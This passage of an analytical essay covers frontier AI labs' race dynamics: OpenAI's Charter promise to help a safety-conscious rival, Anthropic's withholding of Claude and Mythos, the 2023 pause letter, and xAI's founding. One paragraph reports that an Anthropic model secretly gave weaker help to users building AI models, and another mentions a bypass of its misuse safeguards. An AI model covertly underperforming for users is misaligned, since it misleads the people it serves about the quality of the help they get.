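In September 2026, Greg Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. His remark does not activate the clause. If he is right, no rival can get there first, but he may be wrong, in which case a rival still could. The blog Tech Trenches pointed out that OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra left out GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval comes closer to the Charter's definition of AGI than OpenAI's other tests do. Astra's near-perfect scores in mathematics and puzzles are weaker evidence that it meets that definition.

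Rivals have forecast advanced AI soon enough to raise the question of whether the promise applies. Dario Amodei wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026. But his forecast was about the technology and gave no odds for his own company. Even a confident forecast for the whole field may not be enough to trigger the promise. If there is a 90% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and three labs are equally likely to be first, each has only a 30% chance of being first.

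OpenAI has also not conceded that anyone is ahead of it. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced a more powerful model called Mythos, OpenAI told investors that its computing capacity gave it a key advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026).

The public record therefore doesn't show that a rival has met the trigger, but Pachocki's September 2026 warning about scaling suggests that the worry behind the clause has come true.

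That same month, Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to describe how it had prepared to carry it out. The group did not demand that OpenAI step aside at once. OpenAI is not known to have replied. Its leaders Altman and Brockman have since defended competition in general terms, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that commercial competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power.

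### How the promise became more expensive

OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors as a nonprofit, according to the open letter. Those donors had no profits to lose if OpenAI stopped competing. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary because it expected to need billions of dollars, mostly for computing power and staff.

On paper, the new structure protected the promise. OpenAI announced that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the company's obligation to the Charter first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake. The company's operating agreement, quoted in *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, also put the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Fortune (2019) reported that the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive the rest.

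This cap would have mattered most in the situation OpenAI wrote the clause for. Suppose an investor put in $10 million and AGI would multiply its value a thousandfold. If OpenAI stepped aside, the investor would lose $1 billion with the cap, and the nonprofit would forgo the other $9 billion. Without the cap, the investor would lose all $10 billion and so have ten times as much reason to object. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited both the clause and the cap as ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

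But the promise may have lost some of its force within about a year. While OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's 2019 investment, Amodei, then a senior researcher at the company, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. Keeping the clause was at the top, and Altman agreed. According to a New Yorker article quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei found a provision as the deal was closing that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this.

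The story comes largely from Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main rival. A veto over mergers would not have stopped OpenAI from halting its own work or helping a rival in other ways, but it gave an investor control over merging, the most complete way to help. Amodei left in 2020 with several colleagues to found Anthropic, and the split added to the competitive pressure the clause was meant to relieve. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the two companies' rivalry.

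In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, which it could do because it answered to humanity and not to shareholders (Fortune, 2023). According to press reports, the board also approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic, and he declined. This was perhaps the closest OpenAI has come to merging with a rival, although the board is not known to have invoked the clause. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. A board that tried to stop OpenAI from competing could expect similar resistance. By May 2025 Altman also had much tighter control of the board, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025).

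OpenAI restructured again in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders'. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The restructuring ended the profit caps. Two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment, according to Ebrahim (2026). That is more than 300 times what donors had given the nonprofit. Transformer reported that OpenAI also promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI might still owe that money if it stopped competing.

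The Foundation would lose heavily too. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion in September 2026, and that stake funds its charitable work. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the corporation's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the new structure.

The directors may still be free to stop competing. Under the agreement with California, the corporation's board must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in matters of safety and security. It is unclear whether a decision to stop competing counts as such a matter, because OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security."

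### A broken promise or one that never fell due

OpenAI can argue that it has not broken its promise, because no rival has met the conditions. Each leading lab doubts that the other is safer, and some insiders distrust both. Curi and colleagues reported that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". If he is right, neither would qualify for the other's help.

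But under the Charter a rival only has to be safety-conscious, so OpenAI could consider itself the more careful company and still be obliged to help Anthropic. In October 2026 OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google to set up a standards body for frontier AI, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). This suggests OpenAI takes their interest in safety seriously, although companies also negotiate standards with rivals they distrust. If OpenAI instead insists that a rival be safer by OpenAI's own estimate, the promise will hardly ever apply, because employees who think a rival is safer can go and work for it, leaving the decision to those who disagree.

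The doubts about rivals explain why OpenAI has not stepped aside, but not why it weakened the promise in advance. It gave Microsoft a veto over mergers, removed the profit caps and left the promise out of its 2026 principles, all while keeping it would have meant giving up more and more. This pattern fits commitment failure. OpenAI needed money to stay at the frontier, so it may have made the first two changes without meaning to escape the clause. Still, it could have prepared to keep its word with little effort, for example by publishing criteria for a qualifying rival. It is not known to have done so in the eight years since it published the Charter.

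Insincerity is a less convincing explanation for the early years. The promise probably helped OpenAI recruit people who worried about AI, but Amodei is unlikely to have made it his top demand if everyone at OpenAI had seen it as a slogan. The agreements that investors and employees signed would also have been an odd precaution if nobody had meant to keep the promise.

OpenAI's leaders may also have come to see concentrated power as a greater danger than a race. Altman wrote in April 2026 that AGI was like a "ring of power" and that the solution was "for no one to have the ring", as Euronews reported. On this view, combining the leading labs' resources in one project could be dangerous, even if the project were careful. The 2018 Charter had also warned against concentrating power, but it treated a race late in AGI's development as a reason to join forces.

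In October 2026 Altman told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One was a merger of the leading labs, which resembles the 2018 promise. According to Huxiu, he preferred an international regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also told them that OpenAI could not risk falling behind while it waited for everyone to agree. A company caught in a collective action problem would reason this way, but the 2018 clause applies only once a rival is ahead, and it does not let OpenAI wait for the others to agree.

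## Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, when the company was about a year old and had about 50 staff. Amodei knew that releasing Claude could bring fame and fortune, but that summer he decided to keep it for internal safety testing, according to Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*.

OpenAI was also working on chat assistants, and had considered releasing one in March 2023 alongside its next large model, GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. They had about two weeks, according to people who spoke to Reuters for a report carried by Daily Sabah. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and it quickly became the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

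Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft added one to its search engine, Bing, the next day. Anthropic spent the early months of 2023 testing Claude privately with companies including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, and opened it to more customers on 14 March (*Introducing Claude*, 2023). OpenAI released GPT-4 the same day.

### Why Anthropic waited

Accounts of the motive differ. The earliest is in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay Anthropic published six days before Claude's launch. Anthropic mentioned the decision when explaining that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It wrote that it had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

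Four months later, Roose (2023) gave a different reason in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, a New York Times report based on weeks inside the company. He wrote that employees feared people would misuse the model. In February 2026, Amodei again gave speed as a concern, saying on a podcast that Anthropic had worried a release would "kick off an arms race", as NDTV reported.

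The 2023 essay is the best evidence that concern about speeding up rivals influenced the decision, because Anthropic wrote it closest to the event. But the essay's condition for release, that the public could already use a similar chatbot, also fits a concern about misuse. Releasing another chatbot at that point does less to speed up rivals and gives less help to anyone planning to misuse it.

### What the delay bought and what it cost

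Amodei estimated in the same podcast that "probably the world gained a few months". That is plausible if Anthropic would otherwise have released Claude in the summer of 2022. OpenAI would probably have responded quickly, and the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT would have started about three months earlier.

The result looks worse if the alternative was for Anthropic not to build a chatbot at all. OpenAI might then have released ChatGPT in March 2023, three and a half months later than it did. Claude may therefore have brought the race forward even though the public could not use it. This is uncertain, since OpenAI had only considered the March date, and co-founder John Schulman was reportedly building a chat interface separately.

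OpenAI had heard that a rival had a chatbot project, but Reuters' sources did not describe any rumour that the rival had decided to wait. In the assurance game, news of the project alone lowers *p*, the expected chance of a rival slowing down, which makes racing more attractive. Anthropic could have announced its decision to hold Claude back, but it would have had to reveal how good Claude was, which might have set off the same scramble.

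Perrigo estimated that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei said the company had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Reuters reported that Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, until an update to its programming tool, Claude Code, put it ahead in late 2025. The delay can't be the only reason Anthropic fell behind. When Perrigo wrote, it was still the smallest and least well-financed of the frontier developers, and it concentrated on selling to businesses.

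Many people in AI safety took the decision as proof that Anthropic put safety above money. In October 2023, researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, published a study of costly signals that included the release of language models as a case. They treated the delay of Claude as an "installment cost", which the sender of a signal incurs over time rather than at the outset. One of the researchers, Helen Toner, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

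A signal's credibility depends on what its sender expects to give up, and in mid-2022 nobody knew how popular chatbots would become. Even OpenAI was in no hurry until November. Amodei was therefore giving up a chance of great success, which was worth less than the billions that hindsight suggests. Still, the delay is hard to explain as a publicity exercise, because Anthropic didn't publish its account until March 2023, when it had already lost the head start.

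### What Anthropic's leaders learned

By 2024 Amodei thought that withholding Claude had probably been right, but told Perrigo it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared the choice to a prisoner's dilemma in which the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that act responsibly. He wanted to remove the dilemma by changing the incentives, and did not conclude that Anthropic should keep making the sacrifice.

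In the 2026 podcast he described the episode as a "one-time overhang", a temporary advantage that Anthropic had chosen not to use. Once another company had released a chatbot, he said, the arms race had begun and Anthropic could release its own. As in the assurance game, Anthropic held back only as long as the other companies did.

Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. The launch surprised some people in AI safety who had understood from conversations with Anthropic's leaders that the company would only release models slightly behind the best public ones. Others thought these people had read too much into private remarks and a line in the 2023 essay. Anthropic is not known to have published such a promise, so the launch was not clearly a broken commitment, though the company was no longer waiting for other developers to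 release models that capable first.

### The argument for a race to the top

Amodei's name for the alternative is a "race to the top", in which a careful company competes so successfully that rivals copy its safety practices. The argument has five steps:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not careful developers take part.
2. Making it safe requires research on models at or near the frontier.
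3. A careful developer with such models can set an example that rivals follow and give lawmakers evidence about the risks.
4. A developer that falls far behind loses its access to frontier models and most of its influence.
5. A careful developer should therefore build frontier models and sell them successfully enough to pay for the next ones.

To support the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that the computing power used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and that more computing power had reliably produced better models. Training still cost far less than scientific projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope, so spending had plenty of room to grow. Amodei told Perrigo that anyone with enough money could build the technology.

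According to Roose, the founders first considered doing safety research on other companies' models but decided they needed their own. Anthropic's essay gave several reasons. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as debate and Constitutional AI (which trains a model to follow a written list of principles), work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only experiments on them could produce convincing proof. It promised to "sound the alarm" if safety research failed.

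These reasons support having access to frontier models more than they support selling them. Amodei's case for selling, he told Roose, was that a company that never ships anything may solve the safety problems while the public keeps using other companies' less safe models. Money is another reason to sell. Amodei said in 2024 that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and predicted about $1 billion for that year's frontier models. On that trend, the next generation would cost about $10 billion. Jack Clark, a co-founder, described Anthropic's "essential bet" as showing that safer technology makes more money.

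The argument then depends on whether rivals copy the careful company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, offered evidence from hiring. He wrote that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few candidates have done so, he wrote, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. He added that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

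Amodei named no companies or practices in that passage, so outsiders can't check how often this happens. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the mechanism but suspected it could exaggerate what candidates want. A candidate who hopes to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices, and a rival that hears about the praise may overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits.

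Hiring pressure is also likely to lead companies to adopt easy precautions well before it leads them to slow down. A company that loses good researchers because it publishes too little about safety can easily publish more. If it loses them because it builds models too fast, it has to weigh keeping them against falling behind in the race.

Amodei denied that a race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He admitted that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field.

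### Does a careful entrant make the race worse?

Critics had raised this problem from the start. In *Anthropic*, notes on the company's 2023 essay, Matuschak objected that the company had not discussed its own incentives to accelerate or how its actions would affect other labs. The essay acknowledged that safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology and called the trade-off a balancing act, but it didn't estimate how large the benefits or risks were.

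In Gan's illustrative scenarios, a third racing lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. The lab's research and example would have to reduce the total risk by about 29% just to offset the risk it added by joining. It would have much less to offset if its rivals would have raced just as hard without it.

The release of ChatGPT is some evidence that they would not have. The rivalry has continued. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models, told Reuters that whenever either Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model, people bet that the other will soon follow.

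Some critics in AI safety circles argue that Anthropic's founders, through their work before the company existed, helped create the race they later called inevitable. Amodei led the teams at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of his co-founders helped discover the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. The journalist Karen Hao has reported that he urged OpenAI to scale its language models as fast as possible but to delay releasing them, much as Anthropic later did with Claude. Google had invented the underlying technology, but its leaders did not treat large language models as urgent until ChatGPT threatened their business.

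The founders argued at the time that another company would soon have taken the same step. Nobody can test this claim, though Google's hesitation is evidence against it. The history is better evidence about the founders' judgement than about what Anthropic should do now, because by 2023 several well-funded companies were building large models and would have continued without Anthropic. At least one employee of a rival lab has welcomed Anthropic's existence because they feared that a single company would otherwise control the technology.

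Amodei replied that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, because the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agreed that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but wrote that it sometimes does not and sometimes has little choice.

### Setting norms from second place

A company could try to keep most of its influence while doing less to speed up the race. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic can race to the top from second place. Amodei conceded in a footnote that the method "still works to some extent", though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

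A company can reduce risk more from second place than from the lead, even if it has less influence there. Suppose that a leading company raises the risk from the whole field by 50% by making everyone hurry, and that its example then cuts this risk by 40%. The result is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or 10% less risk than if the company did not exist. In second place, it might raise the risk by only 10% and then cut it by 25% through its example. The result is 1.1 × 0.75 = 0.825, or 17.5% less risk. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is why Amodei would have to compare both effects to make a case for leading.

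Anthropic's own history suggests that a company can influence other developers' safety policies from second place. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, when GPT-4 was ahead of Claude, and OpenAI published a similar policy that December. Anthropic could answer that a company aiming for second place may drop to fifth and lose the frontier models its research needs.

Mowshowitz's more basic complaint was that Anthropic's "top" is "woefully inadequate". If rivals copy practices that can't control superintelligent AI, the copying reduces the risk very little, while the race continues to raise it. Amodei thinks that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. They disagree about the strategy largely because they disagree about how hard the technical problem is.

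### Who stays to build it

Anthropic's promise to stop depends on the people who would have to make that decision. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, told Roose in 2023 that a developer who believed language models could threaten human existence should stop building more advanced ones. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

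Amodei had answered Liang with a thought experiment. If everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, he said, only people who didn't care would build it. Roose found this the least convincing of Amodei's arguments, partly because it depends on Anthropic's motives staying pure even when safety begins to hurt its competitive position.

Departures could weaken that safeguard even if nobody's motives change. Imagine a lab with 100 employees, 30 of whom think the work is too dangerous to continue. If 20 of those 30 resign, the share who want to stop falls from 30% to 12.5%, although no one has changed their mind and the evidence is the same. The lab is then less likely to notice that it should stop. This supports Amodei's case for staying, but it also gives outsiders a reason to distrust a lab's judgement about its own work, since many of those who disagreed may already have left.

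A large enough exodus could have the opposite effect. Amodei says that companies change their practices when they lose recruits over them. If so, researchers who refuse to work at any lab that builds too fast should put pressure on all such labs, including Anthropic. The pressure would be strongest if the researchers were hard to replace.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic again held back a finished model, this time because the model was so good at hacking that Anthropic considered a broad release irresponsible. On 7 April it published a 244-page report on the model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was its most capable. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a publication on AI governance, Anthropic gave access only to selected technology companies, through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could get ahead before less careful developers had equivalent models.

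Altman called Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos "fear-based marketing", Axios reported. The charge is more plausible here than it would be for Claude in 2022, because Anthropic advertised Mythos's power while withholding it. The announcement also showed rivals what was now possible. Since the restriction applied only to outsiders, Anthropic could keep using the model in its own research, so the decision did little to slow the field.

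The value of the head start depended on how soon rivals caught up. OpenAI was already worried in early August about the possible hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September. Defenders therefore had at most about five months before the public could use a rival model that OpenAI described as better than Anthropic's best. Other developers may have matched Mythos at hacking earlier.

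Anthropic itself did not wait that long. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse, as Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune. Someone soon bypassed the safeguards, and the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The company then disabled the model for every customer. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, it argued that the bypass had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. If so, rivals had already matched Fable at finding simple flaws, but not necessarily the difficult ones that had worried Anthropic in April.

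Anthropic launched Fable with one measure meant to limit the pace of AI development. It had secretly weakened the model's help with building frontier language models, because it feared "accelerating other AI developers" that might lack adequate safeguards. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it dropped the secrecy within about a day, and Fable began openly passing such requests to a weaker model. Stratechery took the policy as a sign that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models, and said that Anthropic's safety decisions tend to suit its business. The 2026 measure slowed only Anthropic's competitors, whereas in 2022 the company had tried to slow the race by giving up its own head start.

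## The 2023 call for a pause and the founding of xAI

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic opened Claude to more customers. The letter called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wrote that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control.

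The institute's letter calling for a pause cited OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which said that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. The institute replied, "That point is now."

The proposed pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. If the companies couldn't arrange it quickly, governments were to impose it. These terms suit a collective action problem because they would let each company verify that its rivals had stopped, and they back the agreement with the threat of a government ban.

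The institute also proposed work to be done during the pause. Labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. Developers would help lawmakers set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, decide who is liable for harm, and pay for safety research.

The threshold was vaguer, because the institute did not define "more powerful" and a lab can't be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained it. The pause also covered only training, so a company could have kept building new products on GPT-4. Altman complained that such products raised safety issues that the institute had "totally left out", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.

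By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed. They included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. Two researchers who had modelled the race also signed: Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Askell, and The Anh Han, who led *To regulate or not*. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, and three researchers at Google's AI lab DeepMind signed too. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

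### How the labs answered

On a New York Times podcast on 31 March, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop. He replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" Fortune (2023) reported that he saw no effective way to pause without government involvement.

At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April, Altman said he agreed with parts of the letter but thought it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said OpenAI had spent more than six months between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it, partly to study its safety (Business Today, 2023). He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time".

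If "some time" meant six months or more, OpenAI was already planning to do most of what the institute wanted. Promising to pause would have required little change to its plans, but it would have taken away OpenAI's freedom to respond if Google caught up and made it harder to refuse a longer pause later. Altman's plan is therefore poor evidence of restraint, because OpenAI did not visibly give up anything for it.

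Others thought a pause was unworkable. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called it "not plausibly implementable" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google that spring to warn about AI, objected that the research would go ahead in China anyway.

Google could have answered Pichai's objection by offering to pause if OpenAI and the other leading labs also paused and let inspectors check. None of the leading labs appears to have made such an offer in 2023. It would have carried little risk, because it would have bound a lab only if its rivals accepted. It should have appealed to any company that wanted to stop and was held back only by its rivals. But nobody had a reliable way to check what a rival was training, so such an offer might not have led to a pause.

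Gizmodo wrote in 2025 that the labs had ignored the pause, citing OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025. Both models came out long after the six months would have ended, so they don't show what OpenAI was training during that time.

### The one-sentence statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a different text, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety announced it in *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Meta's leaders did not sign, but more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers did, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

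The statement set no deadline, threshold or task, so a company could sign it and carry on as before. Fortune (2023) noted that Altman, who had criticised the pause letter for lacking nuance, endorsed this 22-word statement.

Signing carried some risk for an executive, because telling lawmakers that his industry might cause human extinction makes strict regulation more likely. But the same warning can impress investors, so the signature alone doesn't prove that he is sincere.

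The three men's choice of which text to sign is more telling. They did not sign the call for a six-month pause but later signed a text that required nothing of them, as the signaling explanation predicts. But Hinton made the same choice, and he had just given up his job at Google to speak freely. A person could sincerely fear extinction and still think that a six-month pause would fail.

### Musk's signature and Musk's company

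Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. On 9 March 2023 he registered a company called X.AI in Nevada with himself as the only director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. Fortune reported on 31 March that he had signed the pause letter that week, about three weeks after the registration.

The press found the Nevada filing in April, and eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* pointed out that it conflicted with Musk's signature on the call for a pause. Musk did not announce the company, now written xAI, until 12 July. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reported that its mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Two days later Musk said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023).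 xAI's first model, Grok-1, followed on 3 November.

On the day he announced xAI, Musk said he would pause the development of superintelligent AI if he could, but he did not think this was realistic. He had therefore decided to "grow an AI in a good way", by which he meant training it to be as curious and truthful as possible. He expected such an AI to favour humanity because humanity is interesting, according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*.

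This is the weaker form of the belief that one's own lead makes the world safer. Musk would rather everyone stopped, but if they won't, he wants a better AI among the competitors. But he registered the company 13 days before the date on the letter, so he can't have been reacting to the labs' rejection of the pause, though he may have expected it. In June 2023 he said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record. Registering a company is also cheap and doesn't prove that he had already decided to build a frontier model.

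OpenAI (2025) gave a less flattering account in a court filing against Musk. It alleged that the pause would have stalled OpenAI while everyone else, and Musk in particular, caught up. It also said he had used the months before the July announcement to recruit researchers for a rival to OpenAI. These are a litigant's claims about a competitor, but readers can check part of them against the dates and the wording of the letter.

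The pause would not have held xAI back. According to xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company developed Grok-1 in about four months, starting around July, when a six-month pause would still have been in force. But Grok-1 scored 73% on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4, and was also weaker at mathematics and programming. This put it below the institute's threshold, so xAI could have trained it without breaking the pause.

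A pause would have given Musk only a limited advantage, though. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by mid-September 2022, and xAI had not matched it by November 2023, almost 14 months later. Halting OpenAI for six months would have closed less than half of that gap. By Altman's account, OpenAI wasn't training a successor at the time, so the pause might have delayed it by much less than six months. Google and Anthropic were closer behind OpenAI and had more to gain from delaying it, yet their leaders didn't sign.

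A pause that restrains only the leader can also make the race more dangerous by narrowing the lead. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at 0.5, a pause that let the follower halve a lead of 0.4 would raise the risk of disaster from 20% to 60% once the race resumed. The institute's answer was the shared safety rules, which would have stopped the labs from competing by cutting precautions.

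Musk's conduct is weak evidence either way. When he signed, he had no model to stop training, so he gave up no more by signing than Altman did by signing the May statement. Telling readers of the letter that he had just registered an AI company would have been a better sign of good faith. In April 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer asked him why he hadn't told them. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to live coverage by Lopatto and Robertson (2026). The jury found that he had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, so its verdict doesn't settle what he intended in 2023.

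Whatever his motive, Musk added a competitor by founding xAI. By Gan's illustrative figures, a fourth racing lab would have to reduce the total risk by about 7% to offset the risk it added by joining. xAI would probably have to do this by setting an example for other labs, since Musk testified that it was smaller than its main rivals and unlikely to reach AGI first. It has not set a strong example, as the Future of Life Institute itself has since given the company low marks for safety.

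### Would the time have been useful?

Amodei endorsed slowing AI development in September 2026, but he did not think the institute had been right to call for a pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception or hacking. He wrote that studying them to learn about alignment was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By comparison, he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

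He has a good case on alignment research. A pause gives researchers more time with the models that exist when it begins, but not with the later models that can deceive and act on their own. A lab that can take only one six-month pause will learn more by taking it in 2026 than in 2023.

Even so, "bacteria" is too strong. OpenAI had found more than six months of work to do on GPT-4 before releasing it, and Altman said in April 2023 that safety issues remained. Anthropic was already using Constitutional AI, one of the safety methods it thought worked only on large models.

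A pause could also have helped lawmakers, even if people learned little from GPT-4 during it. If stopping for six months in 2023 had delayed every later model by six months, governments would have had six more months to prepare for the models of 2026. The real gain would have been smaller, because the institute wanted AI research in general to continue, and chips and training methods would have improved during the pause. If the labs had then made up half the lost time, governments would have gained three months.

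Much of the institute's list could be done without a deceptive model, including setting up a regulator, counting the chips in a data centre and writing a liability law. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* supported the pause in 2023 because AI seemed likely to change faster than society could absorb it, despite steeply discounting anything Musk had to say. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in the press release for the extinction statement that it was "not too early" to set up institutions.

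Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in the same essay that more time for public deliberation is good, and he cited his July 2023 testimony to the US Senate as an example of Anthropic's support for regulation. Earlier in 2026, he had also counted it as a benefit that Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude "probably" gained the world a few months, although the models of 2022 were even weaker.

Much of the institutional work was still undone in summer 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The same month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had recently published similar calls for prompt regulation of frontier AI.

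This shows that an early start would have been valuable, but it also casts doubt on how much a pause would have helped. Governments did not finish the job in more than three years, so six more months probably would not have made the difference. Musk himself suggested in July 2023 that policymakers should spend a few years learning about AI before moving on to oversight. On that timetable, the pause would have ended long before any rules existed. Governments could also have begun without a pause. The institute was probably right that the legal work was urgent in 2023. Amodei was probably also right that six months without new training runs would have taught researchers little about the systems that worry him now.

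### The 2025 statement against superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). This time it asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build such AI safely and controllably (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

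More than 134,000 people have signed the call for a ban, over four times as many as signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed both. Hinton, who had opposed the pause, signed the call for a ban.

Altman, Amodei, Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had not signed when the institute released the statement, according to Gizmodo. Hassabis seems not to have signed either. A forum post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, urged Hassabis, Amodei and Musk to sign, and called it suspiciously convenient that lab leaders who say they want coordination also insist it can't happen.

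A leader could have honest reasons to refuse. The ban had no end date, and its requirement of broad scientific agreement might keep it in place for decades. Someone who thinks superintelligence will cure diseases, or that an authoritarian state would ignore the ban, could reject it and still support a short joint pause.

Musk also now had far more to lose by slowing down. When he signed the 2023 letter, xAI was a few weeks old and had no model. By the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's court filing, xAI valued itself at $80 billion and had a supercomputer with 100,000 advanced chips. Musk did not sign that October's statement, although he backed a slower pace again in 2026.

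## Safety policies that loosen when rivals move ahead

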